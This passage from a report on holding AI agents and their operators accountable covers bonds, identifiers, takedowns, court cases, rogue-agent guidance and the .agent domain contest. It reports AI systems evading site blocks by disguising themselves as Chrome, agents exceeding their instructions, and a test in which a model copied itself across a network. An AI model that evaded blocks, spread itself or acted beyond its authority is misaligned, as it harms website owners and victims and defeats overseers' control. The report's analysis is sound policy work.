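Faster removal reduces the operator's profit less than the table suggests. Removing the agent after one day instead of two halves the profit per identity, but the operator can use twice as many identities in the same time, so its daily profit falls only from $195 to $190. Abuse becomes unprofitable when removal takes less than *c*/*r* days, which is 72 minutes here. Registrars have acted about that quickly on some phishing domains, but only when the time is counted from when a blocklist found them. A reviewer with an hour to decide will also make more mistakes, so honest operators will need a quick appeal.

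The bond seems cheap for honest newcomers, who get it back, but the calculation assumes that every abuser forfeits it. If the deciding body could prove only half the cases, the bond would have to exceed $780 to remove the expected profit. The amount also has to fit the number of agents. A bond for each agent would require $400,000 from an honest firm that runs a thousand, while one $400 bond for the whole firm would hardly deter a fraudster who ran a thousand. A nonrefundable fee would deter the same abuse but cost honest operators much more. Friedman and Resnick note that fees let a community trust its newcomers but exclude people who would gain little from joining, such as a hobbyist whose agent earns nothing.

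Insurance compensates victims but barely deters an abusive operator, who pays the same premium as everyone else and passes most of the loss to honest policyholders. It becomes a deterrent only if the insurer screens applicants or recovers its payments from the operator afterwards. Insurers also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so to compensate fraud victims, a policy would have to pay them even when it did not protect the operator who committed the fraud.

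Slower trust is the most expensive option for honest newcomers in this example, and a patient abuser can get around it. Suppose he runs an agent honestly for 30 days, at a cost of $1 a day, and then cheats for two. He makes $360 per identity, or about $11 a day. But if he starts 16 agents two days apart, one is always ready to cheat, and he makes $180 a day. Waiting deters him only if something limits how many identities he can hold.

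Friedman and Resnick propose such a limit. An issuer would give each person one pseudonym for each "social arena", such as a group of related support forums, and never replace it. An abusive operator would then make $390 once instead of every two days. Ford and Strauss, two computer scientists, similarly blame most failures of accountability on how easily people can discard online identities, rather than on anonymity itself. They propose handing out pseudonyms at in-person gatherings, one to each person.

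For agents, the limit would have to apply to operators, since one honest company may need thousands of agents. The limit would also create a market in other people's identities, and a fraudster who bought one for $50 would still make $350 with it.

### Who else learns what the agent was doing

An identifier that lets a victim find an operator can also let a company track an ordinary person. A person who uses an agent to look for a new job, manage an illness or find a cheaper flat may reveal more to the services involved than she would by browsing. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. An airline that sees only her visit learns little, but a company that could link all her agent's requests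 might learn about her condition, her budget and the interview.

Flanagan wrote after the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, where identifying agents was a recurring theme. One working group deals with how users authorise software to act for them, and another with identities for software across several systems. Both discussed the difference between a program and one running copy of it. If a booking agent starts a second agent to compare hotels, the hotel may need to know which program is calling, which copy, or only that it has permission to book. A separate session covered delegation and tracing what agents do.

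Her main point is that permission and identity are separate questions. A hotel can check that an agent may spend up to $300 without learning whose money it is. This is a good argument against demanding a name for every transaction, but it doesn't help the victim of a harmful act that the agent was permitted to do or needed no permission to do, because the victim has to find someone to hold responsible.

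The licence-plate proposal deals with this by giving the name to a registry but not to the hotel. Its identifiers are "pairwise", which in identity systems normally means that each service sees a different one. This would stop hotels from combining their records to track a guest, but also from warning each other about a fraudulent agent. Only the registry could recognise that complaints from 50 hotels concerned the same operator, so it would need to collect complaints as well as names. A leak or an abusive government request would then expose far more.

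ANS has a different weakness, which is that its log is public and permanent. This suits a travel firm that wants customers to find it, but a private person who registers an agent under her own domain would leave a lasting record of when she registered it and each version she used. The domain name system at least lets registrants keep their contact details out of the public directory. Courtney and colleagues recommend techniques that hide which agents a person looks up, but leave it to the directories to adopt them.

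Friedman and Resnick's separate arenas offer a compromise between accountability and privacy. If all payment services formed one arena, a fraudulent operator expelled by one service could lose access to all of them, but nobody could link its payments to its medical searches. A wider arena makes expulsion more serious but exposes more of each person's life to anyone who can link the records. Hadfield and colleagues similarly want stricter identification for riskier acts, such as opening a bank account or ordering biological materials.

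The Philadelphia tip page would be a difficult case under any of these rules. Witnesses to a murder often have good reason to stay anonymous, and some may want an agent to help them write. If the page accepted tips without an identifier, a careless or malicious operator could leave out an agent's identifier. If it required identifiers from agents, human witnesses might have to prove they were not agents, and some would probably give up.

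## Who can cut off a misbehaving agent today

A fraudster's agent that advertises nonexistent flats and collects deposits depends on several companies. The fraudster may use one company's model and another's server, send messages with a ready-made tool, advertise on a property website and take the deposits by card. Each company can withdraw something the agent needs but sees only part of the fraud. Courts and regulators can demand the rest of the evidence, but they take much longer.

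| Who | What it sees | What it can withdraw | How fast | What gets round it | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Messages to and from the model, account details | Access to the model | Minutes | A new account, another model | The developer |
| Host | The customer, payments and traffic | The server | Minutes to days | Another host, a private machine | The host |
| Tool or agent directory | Listings, often code | The listing | Minutes to days | Installed copies, a new name | The directory, if anyone |
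| Relying service | Conduct on its own site | The account or all access | Minutes | Posing as a human visitor | The service, if anyone |
| Payment network | Payer, payee and amount | The card or merchant account | Seconds for one payment | Other payment methods | Usually a bank |
| Certificate issuer | The domain and the key | The certificate | Usually 1 to 5 days | A new certificate, services that don't check | The issuer |
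| Court | Evidence from the parties | Whatever it can order a party to stop | Days to years | An unknown or foreign defendant | A higher court |
| Regulator | Reports and records it demands | Permission to offer a product, in some cases | Weeks to years | Operators outside its reach | Usually a court |

These are rough times, counted from when someone decides to act. Noticing the problem can take far longer, as it did in Philadelphia.

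### Stopping the flat scam

The developer may be the first to notice that the agent has offered the same flat to 30 people, because its model writes the messages. If the developer bans the operator's account, every copy of the agent that uses that account stops working. But the operator can open another account under a stolen name or switch to a different developer's model. Anthropic lets customers appeal a ban, but its own staff decide the appeal.

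The host can stop the agent's program, which a registrar cannot do by suspending a domain name. The host knows who pays for the server but normally has no reason to read what the customer stores on it.

Victims are most likely to complain to the property website, because they know where they saw the advertisement. The website can immediately delete the listing and close the account, but the agent can carry on elsewhere.

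The card networks come closest to solving the problem of operators who start again under a new name. Mastercard runs a shared list called MATCH, where banks report merchants they have dropped for fraud and certain other reasons. Other banks check the list before they accept a new merchant. It includes the names of a business's owners, so they can't escape it just by changing the company name, and an entry normally lasts five years. A merchant who believes the entry is wrong generally has to persuade the bank that made it, so the accuser again conducts the review. Victims who paid by card also have a chance to get their money back. But the networks can do nothing about harm that involves no payment, such as a false police tip.

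A certificate issuer confirms that a website controls its domain name. Industry rules require it to revoke a certificate within 24 hours if someone has stolen the key, and within five days for many other faults. Issuers have been reluctant to judge what a website does. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, argued in 2015 that issuers make poor watchdogs for phishing and malware because they see little of a site's content.

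A court can order any of these companies within its jurisdiction to act, and can make the operator repay the deposits. A regulator usually puts pressure on the developer. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, though that would be an extreme response to a single case of rental fraud.

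### Removing malicious tools from directories

Operators often give their agents new abilities by downloading tools from public directories. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software. Older software directories, such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python), usually host the code.

*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) compares how such directories admit and remove entries. Anyone can publish on npm or PyPI after light checks, while Apple's App Store reviews submissions by hand. App stores can also remotely disable a malicious app on phones that already have it. PyPI can "yank" a faulty release, which makes installation software skip it unless a user asks for that exact version, but yanking does not affect installed copies.

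| Directory | What it does with a malicious entry | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | Marks the entry as deleted | General grounds for removal |
| npm | Removes the package and usually leaves a placeholder | Security advisories naming malicious packages |
| PyPI | Can quarantine a project during an investigation, then delete it | Reports on some major incidents |

The MCP Registry's moderation policy is deliberately permissive. It calls for removing illegal content, malware, spam and tools that do not work at all, but not tools that are merely poor or have security flaws. A publisher can appeal by opening a public issue on GitHub. None of the three directories routinely publishes full explanations for its removals, so outsiders cannot easily check how often the directories make mistakes.

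Removing a package from a registry may not stop the copies already installed. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email, had begun secretly copying every message to an outside address. Its author had published 15 harmless versions before adding the line of code that did this, so a review on admission would have found nothing wrong with those versions. The author deleted the package from npm after the discovery, but installed copies kept forwarding email until their users removed them.

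Removing a harmless entry can also do a lot of damage. In 2016 a programmer withdrew all his packages from npm after it transferred one of his package names to a company. One of them, left-pad, was only 11 lines long, but thousands of projects depended on it and could not be built until npm restored it a few hours later. Pautsch and colleagues warn that agents could fail in the same way if many of them rely on a single base agent. They want directories to record whether an agent is active, deprecated, retired or revoked, with a date and a reason for each change. But they leave open who should have the authority to revoke an agent, and suggest that researchers study options such as community boards for disputes.

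### Cloudflare and Perplexity

Cloudflare filters traffic for website owners and handles around 20 per cent of global web traffic, according to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*. It keeps a list of verified bots so that its customers can let them in. These are automated visitors that identify themselves and follow Cloudflare's rules. In August 2025 Cloudflare removed Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, from the list.

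Cloudflare's customers complained that Perplexity was still accessing their pages after they had told its crawlers to stay out. To test this, Cloudflare set up several new websites that search engines had not indexed. Each site's robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors where they may go, barred all of them. Cloudflare also blocked Perplexity's known crawlers with firewall rules. It then asked Perplexity's search engine about the sites and received detailed answers.

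In the post, quoted by Daring Fireball (2025), Cloudflare's engineers wrote that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, Perplexity switched to a generic browser that imitated Chrome on a Mac. Search Engine Journal adds that these visits came from internet addresses Perplexity had not declared. ChatGPT, which Cloudflare tested for comparison, stopped crawling when a site's robots.txt file disallowed it.

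Perplexity accused Cloudflare of incompetence and of seeking publicity. It said Cloudflare had mistaken millions of requests from BrowserBase, an unrelated service that runs browsers in the cloud, for Perplexity's. It also argued that websites should treat an assistant that fetches one page because a user asked about it differently from a crawler that collects pages in bulk.

The first argument casts doubt on Cloudflare's estimate of hidden traffic but does not explain how Perplexity could answer questions about sites that had blocked it. The second is more persuasive, because website owners have used robots.txt mainly to control crawlers. Still, an assistant with a good reason to visit a page does not need to pretend to be Chrome.

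Besides removing Perplexity from its list, Cloudflare updated the rules it maintains for customers to block the disguised visits, CyberScoop reported. No registrar or panel could have cut off access to so many websites so quickly. But Cloudflare had received the complaints, designed the test, judged the result and imposed the penalty, and no independent body reviewed any of it. Cloudflare also had a commercial interest, because a month earlier it had announced that it would block AI scrapers that lacked permission and offer websites a way to charge them. It did publish its evidence, which gave Perplexity something specific to answer.

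### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Three months later, Amazon asked a court to keep another Perplexity product off its website. Comet is a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for a user. Amazon told Perplexity before the release that the assistant would not be welcome. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon says the two companies had already agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024, and that Perplexity later resumed it by disguising the assistant as ordinary Chrome (Engadget, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*).

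Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar Californian law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation and obtained information, causing at least $5,000 in losses within a year. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the ban about a week later (Law360 reported the pause on 17 March).

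On 4 August the appeals court lifted the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out how the judges understood the technology:

1. Comet runs on the shopper's own computer and requests pages from Amazon, like any other browser.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions, such as which button to press.
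4. The assistant carries them out in the shopper's browser.

Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's. The judges then considered whether Perplexity entered Amazon's computers indirectly, through the assistant. They decided that the shopper entered them, with the assistant's help. The assistant could not be the intruder either, because the law covers access by a person and the assistant, "however advanced", is still a tool. The Californian claim failed for the same reason.

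The judges also worried that accepting Amazon's reading of the federal law could make shoppers liable to prosecution for using an assistant, because the law is a criminal statute as well as a basis for lawsuits. When a criminal statute is ambiguous, courts prefer the reading that favours the defendant.

The court in Amazon's case against Perplexity considered only two statutes and one product, and said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that websites now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. Courts might treat an agent differently if it runs on its developer's servers and contacts a website directly. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid such direct connections, so a developer may be able to reduce its legal risk by moving part of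 the program to the user's machine, even though this would not make the agent any safer for the website.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider and called Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court that relied more on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling depends on how Perplexity's system works. The case was still undecided then, ten months after Amazon filed it.

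Contract law looks more promising for Amazon. In a footnote, the appeals court said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users, but those terms bind the shopper more clearly than they bind Perplexity. In a comment on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users instead. He says that websites need to keep out hostile visitors, but that they tend to claim more control than they need, and that ordinary people cannot check every website's terms before they visit.

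On the evening of Sunday 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, without waiting for a court. It had asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and Meta had refused. Users saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. According to Constantin, Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use passwords without seeing them.

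Amazon's complaint about passwords concerns customer security, while its complaint that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages concerns sales. Perplexity has argued in court that Amazon wants to protect its own AI tools and the advertisements it shows shoppers. A relying service may have both security and commercial motives for a block, and Perplexity and Meta have no neutral body to ask which one is behind it.

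### How browser makers punish certificate issuers

Browsers come with a list of trusted certificate issuers and warn users away from sites whose certificates come from anyone else. If a major browser drops an issuer from its list, that issuer has almost nothing left to sell to public websites. Issuers and browser makers write common rules in a body called the CA/Browser Forum, but the forum does not enforce them, and each browser maker decides for itself which issuers to trust.

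In 2015, Google found in public certificate logs that Symantec, one of the largest issuers, had issued certificates for google.com without Google's permission. Symantec said they were for internal testing and dismissed the employees involved. In January 2017, an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found more improper certificates. Google investigated and concluded that Symantec had not properly supervised outside companies that issued certificates in its name. Google said at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec called this exaggerated and put the number of faulty certificates at 127.

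The difference arose partly because Google counted certificates that Symantec's partners might not have checked properly, while Symantec counted only those known to be wrong. The browser makers did not need anyone else to settle the question. Google announced a timetable, Mozilla adopted a similar one for Firefox, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, in 2017. Chrome stopped trusting the old certificates in two stages, in April and October 2018. Mozilla postponed its final stage that October because more than 1 per cent of the million most popular websites were still using the old certificates.

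Browsers stopped accepting new certificates from Entrust after a long series of smaller failures. In 2024 it issued thousands of certificates that broke technical rules, and it delayed revoking many of them because replacing them would have inconvenienced its customers. Mozilla's staff listed the incidents on a public mailing list, where Entrust replied and outside experts criticised its answers. In June, Google announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from November, and Mozilla and Apple later chose November dates too. Existing certificates stayed valid until they expired. Entrust began reselling another issuer's certificates and sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in early 2025.

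In both cases the browser makers gave innocent customers months to switch. When ICANN terminates a registrar, it protects registrants in a similar way, but it has to show a breach of contract and its decisions are open to independent review. Entrust could only try to change the browser makers' minds. Google also issues certificates itself, so it was disciplining a competitor.

But the browser makers had good evidence, because every certificate Chrome accepts must appear in public logs that anyone can search. Ayer could find Symantec's mistakes without its cooperation. Entrust's customers could also replace a certificate without changing their websites. Companies that decide which agent credentials their software accepts could use the same leverage against a careless agent registry. Judging individual agents would be much harder, because their misconduct usually leaves no public record.

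### Models that no developer can withdraw

A developer can cut off an agent only while the model runs on computers the developer controls or supervises. Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without an account, and the developer receives no record of what it writes. Removing the published file later does not affect the copies people already have. An operator can also retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

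Memory limits which models people can run on their own machines. A model's weights take up roughly the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight, in bytes. At four bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes, plus the memory it uses while working. Most people would have to rent machines to run the larger model, so a host could cut them off.

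The small model is enough for many frauds. Once it runs on the fraudster's own laptop, the developer and host can no longer cut it off, so the property website and the bank have to stop him. They may be unable to tell which model wrote the advertisement, so they cannot just refuse every agent that uses it. Doing so would also be unfair, since a doctor might run the same model privately to keep patients' records off other companies' servers.

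Sanctions on agents therefore cannot rely mainly on developers. Account bans are still useful because many operators want the strongest models or do not want to maintain their own. But if developers become much stricter, more abusers will switch to open-weight models, and developers will lose the records that helped them detect abuse.

### Official guidance on rogue agents

In October 2026, three US agencies published advice for organisations whose agents exceed their instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) comes from the national standards institute, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", but its definition of an agent would cover most of today's AI agents. Its ten practices are voluntary:

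| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; trained staff and procedures |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checks on the monitors themselves |
| Respond | Preserving evidence; limiting and shutting down the activity |
| Recover | Verifying containment before restarting the agent |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying the government; informing the public |

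The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access it needs, keeping a list of permitted network addresses and building a way to stop it quickly. They tell organisations to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. They also single out any channel an agent could use to copy a model's weights, since the developer could not control a copy on an outside machine, even if the model is closed.

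The advice is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, is particularly concerned about unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. AISI's tests in July closely fit that description.

The agencies define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. This includes unauthorised messages to outsiders, so it could cover a case like Philadelphia's if the action counted as significant. It excludes fraud that an operator tells an agent to commit. It also excludes hijacking, because the agencies still count an attacker's instructions hidden in a web page as instructions. The definition makes sense for engineers who need to find out why a model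 disobeyed, but a victim needs the agent stopped in all three situations.

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do ask organisations to create a channel for reports from affected third parties and to coordinate with those parties after an incident. Such a channel would help a hospital that found a stranger's agent in its computers, provided the hospital could work out whose agent it was. But the organisation responsible for the agent would receive the report and decide how serious the incident had been. The hospital could not insist on any of these practices, because they are voluntary.

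Developers that sign Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to let users and other third parties report serious incidents through clear channels, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must report to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The report must identify the affected parties, the harm and the root cause. A regulator could use that information to investigate the developer, but the hospital would still have to ask the developer to stop the agent, or block the agent from the hospital's computers.

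## Proposals for a shared body and the contest over .agent

A hospital that finds a stranger's agent in its computers can block it, but usually only the agent's operator or developer can hear the hospital's complaint. Lawyers, engineers and domain name companies have proposed several bodies that could hear such complaints instead. Their proposals differ on who should judge an agent's conduct and what penalty its operator should face.

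| Design | Who judges | What the operator can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Registration in tiers | Courts, and whoever a dispute contract names | A bond and protection from liability |
| Registration tied to legal authority | Software applying the parties' contracts, and courts | The agent's authority to act |
| Arbitration by contract | Arbitrators the parties chose | The disputed deal |
| Decentralised juries | Other users | A certificate, money, reputation or an account |
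| Community-run registry | The registry | A domain name |

Most of these designs exist only on paper. The exceptions are a directory whose users vote on complaints and a company that has applied to ICANN to run a new top-level domain, .agent.

### Registration backed by law

Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that most work on governing AI focuses on which rules to adopt, but law must also provide the means to make and apply them. One of her three examples is a system for registering and identifying autonomous agents.

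Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, designs such a system on the model of company law. It has three tiers:

- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration also records what the agent is for, who is responsible for it, what data it may use and how independently it acts. In return, the operator gets legal protections.
- Full registration requires the operator to post a bond and accept a contract for resolving disputes, written so that both people and software can read it.

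Werbach would encourage operators to register their agents mainly by limiting their liability, much as a company's owners normally risk only the money they put into it. Courts could remove the limit for an operator who abused it. He expects the register to give insurers the information they need to price the risk, so that the system could sustain itself without government mandates.

Registration would be voluntary, but a legislature or the courts would have to recognise the limit on liability, because a private register cannot take away a hospital's right to sue for its full losses. The incentive to register is also weakest for the worst operators. A fraudster who plans to disappear with the money has little use for limited liability and would probably stay outside the register.

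*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes making registration a condition of doing business, as it already is for companies. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) links each agent to a person or company that answers for it, and to contracts that define what it may do. A plug-in checks each significant act against those contracts. For example, if a bank's agent tries to pay more than its limit allows, the plug-in can block the payment or refer the decision to a responsible person.

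Revocation in AULA works as follows:

1. An event that the parties agreed on in advance triggers it, such as a finding of breach, an instruction from the operator or a ruling by an authority that binds them. Any agreed periods for notice and repair run first.
2. The system that holds the agent's records withdraws its authority and alerts the plug-in, which then refuses further acts.
3. Every credential derived from the agent's own credential also becomes invalid, so any agents working under it lose their authority too.
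4. Plug-ins at other companies refuse to deal with the agent once the revocation reaches them.
5. The public register records the revocation.

A company that has not yet received the revocation may keep accepting the credential until it expires. If credentials last 24 hours, a revoked agent could continue trading with some companies for up to a day. Shorter-lived credentials would reduce this risk, but operators would have to renew them more often.

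Unlike the Agent Name Service, AULA also deals with operators who start again with new agents. The registrar would know who is behind each agent and would refuse to register new ones for anyone whose earlier agents had lost their authority. This rule needs more work, because an agent can also lose its authority for an innocent reason, such as an expired contract, and that should not bar its operator. A dishonest operator might also get around the rule by setting up a new company.

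Blycha and colleagues want either a government or an accredited independent body to run the register, with duties to a court or regulator. They would bar anyone who operates agents from running it. But Nooriam, the company that developed AULA's protocols, currently controls their specification and would test whether other companies' software conforms to them. The paper suggests that an independent standards body could take over as adoption grows.

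The hospital has no contract with the operator, so it would gain less from AULA than a bank's business partner would. It would need a ruling from a court or regulator, although the agent's records would help prove its case. California went to court on 16 November 2026, suing OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face in July.

An agent without a registration could still break into the hospital's computers. Blycha and colleagues cite a simplified test by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines in a network in four of five trials. Anthropic had made the machines trivially easy to break into. Blycha and colleagues concede that AULA would not stop such copying. It would only stop the copies from dealing with companies that insist on registration, so it would achieve little until many companies insisted on it.

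### Arbitrators and cancellation periods

Companies whose agents do business with each other can agree in advance on who will settle their disputes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that contracts or marketplace rules name the arbitrators, set standards of evidence and allow time to cancel high-value deals.

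In one example, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller has done nothing wrong. If the rules include a cancellation period, the buyer can withdraw before the seller ships anything. Otherwise, an arbitrator may have to decide who bears the loss.

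Cancelling the deal is a better remedy for this kind of error than suspending the agent, because it repairs the damage and leaves both companies able to trade. None of the sanctions registrars and registries use against domain names can do that. Suspending a fraudulent shop's name, for example, does not return its customers' money.

The report also partly addresses the problem that operators hold most of the evidence. Each company would keep a record of its own agents' actions and sign it cryptographically, and a shared log would reveal later changes. Signing commits the company to one version of events before it knows what the dispute will be about, though it does not prove that an action took place.

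Reid and colleagues acknowledge that arbitration and cancellation work "only at human speed". For problems that develop faster, they suggest automatic measures. For example, several sellers' pricing agents might each learn that cutting prices is unprofitable and settle on high prices without communicating. The marketplace could detect the pattern and suspend the agents automatically. A person would still need to review the suspension soon afterwards, because prices can also rise together when everyone's costs go up.

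All this depends on a shared agreement, which agents that meet on the open internet do not have. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assume that any other agent encountered there may be hostile. An organisation can sharply limit what its own agent can do, or adopt voluntary standards and look for other agents that verifiably follow them. The hospital and the intruder's operator had no agreement, so the hospital would have no arbitrator to turn to.

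### Juries of users

Some designers would rather not give the job of judging and sanctioning AI agents to a government, company or professional arbitrator. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes a worldwide register called ETHOS, run on a blockchain. Developers, regulators, civil society groups and users would vote on its rules, and experts' votes could count for more in their own fields. Agents that met the standards would receive non-transferable certificates.

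When someone filed a dispute, independent verifiers would check the agent's records, and jurors would decide the case for financial rewards. A program would then carry out the decision automatically, for example by fining the operator, compensating the victim or restricting the agent's access to data.

Chaffer and colleagues imagine an agent that distributes humanitarian relief and favours large cities because supplies are cheaper to deliver there. Complete records could prove that the agent neglected remote villages, but not whether that was unfair. Jurors would have to judge this, and automatic enforcement would leave little time to correct their mistakes. The program also could not restrict the agent unless the operator had built the agent to obey it.

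Keeping complete records would itself create a privacy risk. The proposed audit trail would include the raw data behind each decision, such as medical records, in a form that nobody could later change. Encryption would hide sensitive details from most people, but if someone obtained the key, a patient could not have her records removed.

Agentries, a directory of agents, already uses a simpler version. Its *Governance* document explains how users can report a review or an agent and then vote on the report.

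| Stage | Time allowed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 48 hours | At least five users, with 60 per cent in favour |
| Request for an appeal | 24 hours | – |
| Appeal | 48 hours | Seven randomly selected users |

The whole process takes at most five days, compared with about two months for a UDRP case. Penalties are mild. Agentries can hide a review, deduct 5 to 20 reputation points or temporarily suspend an account.

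The vote would be easy to rig. If only five people take part, three can uphold a report, so a seller with three accounts could get a competitor's good reviews hidden. The random jury is much harder to control. Someone who held 10 per cent of all eligible accounts would have a majority on a jury of seven only about 0.3 per cent of the time, and even with 30 per cent of the accounts, the figure is about 13 per cent. But the jury meets only if the losing side appeals within a day, and someone away for the weekend could easily miss that deadline. That may be acceptable when a review is hidden, but not when a business's agent is shut down.

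### Thirteen bids for .agent

The registry for a top-level domain writes many of its own registration rules and can stop a name from working. Whoever wins .agent could therefore decide who may use a .agent name and what they have to prove first. ICANN's 2026 application round, the first since 2012, let companies apply to run .agent.

ICANN published the applications for new top-level domains on 7 October 2026. CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs* counts 13 applicants for .agent, seven for .agi (artificial general intelligence) and five for .asi (artificial superintelligence). The applicants for .agent include OpenAI, Meta, Google's Charleston Road Registry, the registry companies Radix and XYZ, and Open Agent Registry, which runs a group called the Agent Community. Anthropic applied only for .anthropic and .claude. In the 2012 round, .app was the most contested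 ending, according to CircleID's *From Apps to Agents*.

These applicants have different reasons to want .agent. Radix and XYZ earn money by selling domain names, so they have an interest in admitting as many registrants as possible. OpenAI, Meta and Google make agents, and if one of them won, it would set conditions for its competitors' agents.

Applicants had two weeks in October to switch to a replacement name they had submitted earlier. ICANN confirmed the list on 17 November, which it called String Confirmation Day. CaptainDNS's *New gTLD 2026* (2026) reports that 152 of the 287 eligible applications switched. After the switches, 709 of the 1,610 remaining applications still faced a competitor. The count of 13 for .agent dates from before the switches, so the number may now be lower. Applicants that kept .agent still have to compete for it, because identical applications stay in contention,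 as ICANN's *String Contention Resolution* (2025) explains.

Some applicants may also have withdrawn since then. Anyone who withdrew by 27 November could get back 65 per cent of the $227,000 evaluation fee, or about $147,550. ICANN's *Applications* database treats an application's status as final only if the applicant has withdrawn it or ICANN has terminated it, deactivated it or put the new domain into service.

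ICANN is now evaluating the proposed names. Formal objections are due by 16 March 2027, and ICANN has asked governments to submit early warnings by the same date. As of November, it had not set a date for resolving competing applications. Nobody can register a .agent name yet, and nobody knows who will run the registry.

### How ICANN will choose a winner

The Agent Community's best chance is Community Priority Evaluation, which lets an applicant that represents a genuine community take priority over commercial rivals. An applicant has to file as a community from the start, and only 16 of the 1,610 applications did. A panel from the consultancy Analysys Mason will score them, and an applicant needs at least 12 of 16 points. Agent Community's *One piece of the trusted-agent puzzle* gives the maximum for each criterion.

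| Criterion | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| An established community | 6 |
| A close link between the name and the community | 4 |
| Registration policies | 2 |
| Support from the community | 4 |

An applicant could score zero for its registration policies and still pass with 14 points. But if the panel decided there was no real community, the applicant could get at most 10 points and would fail. The procedure therefore mainly tests who is applying, and gives little weight to how they would control agents.

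The Agent Community says it began on 3 January 2025, more than a year before applications opened, and has nearly 30,000 members. It organises events and develops a technical standard for finding agents. *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took* (Nemethi, 2026) lists Hugging Face, Replit and Brave among the group's supporters. Nemethi founded the group and submitted its application about 40 minutes before the deadline.

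The endorsements are probably better evidence than the membership figure. Nemethi says joining takes less than a minute, so the 30,000 members may not all be very committed to the group. Builders and operators of agents share some interests, but they also compete with one another. The people most likely to complain about agents, such as the Philadelphia police, would not normally belong to a community of people who build and run them.

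If the Agent Community fails and at least two applicants remain, ICANN will hold an auction. After 2012, some applicants paid rivals to withdraw, but ICANN's rules for this round forbid that. Dyson, who advises the group, writes that it cannot afford to win a normal auction. Applicants in ICANN's programme for poorer organisations can get a credit of up to 35 per cent of a winning bid, capped at $1.75 million. The credit stops growing once a bid reaches $5 million, which would be a small sum for Meta or Google.

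An AI agent can use a name under .com or any other ending, and the Agent Community itself points out that its technical standard already works with ordinary domain names. Nemethi therefore exaggerates in warning, in Dyson's article, that the winner of an auction for .agent would probably "control the naming layer for every AI agent on the internet". The winner would have more influence if the public came to see .agent as a sign of trustworthiness, as the Agent Community hopes.

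### An accountable operator behind every name

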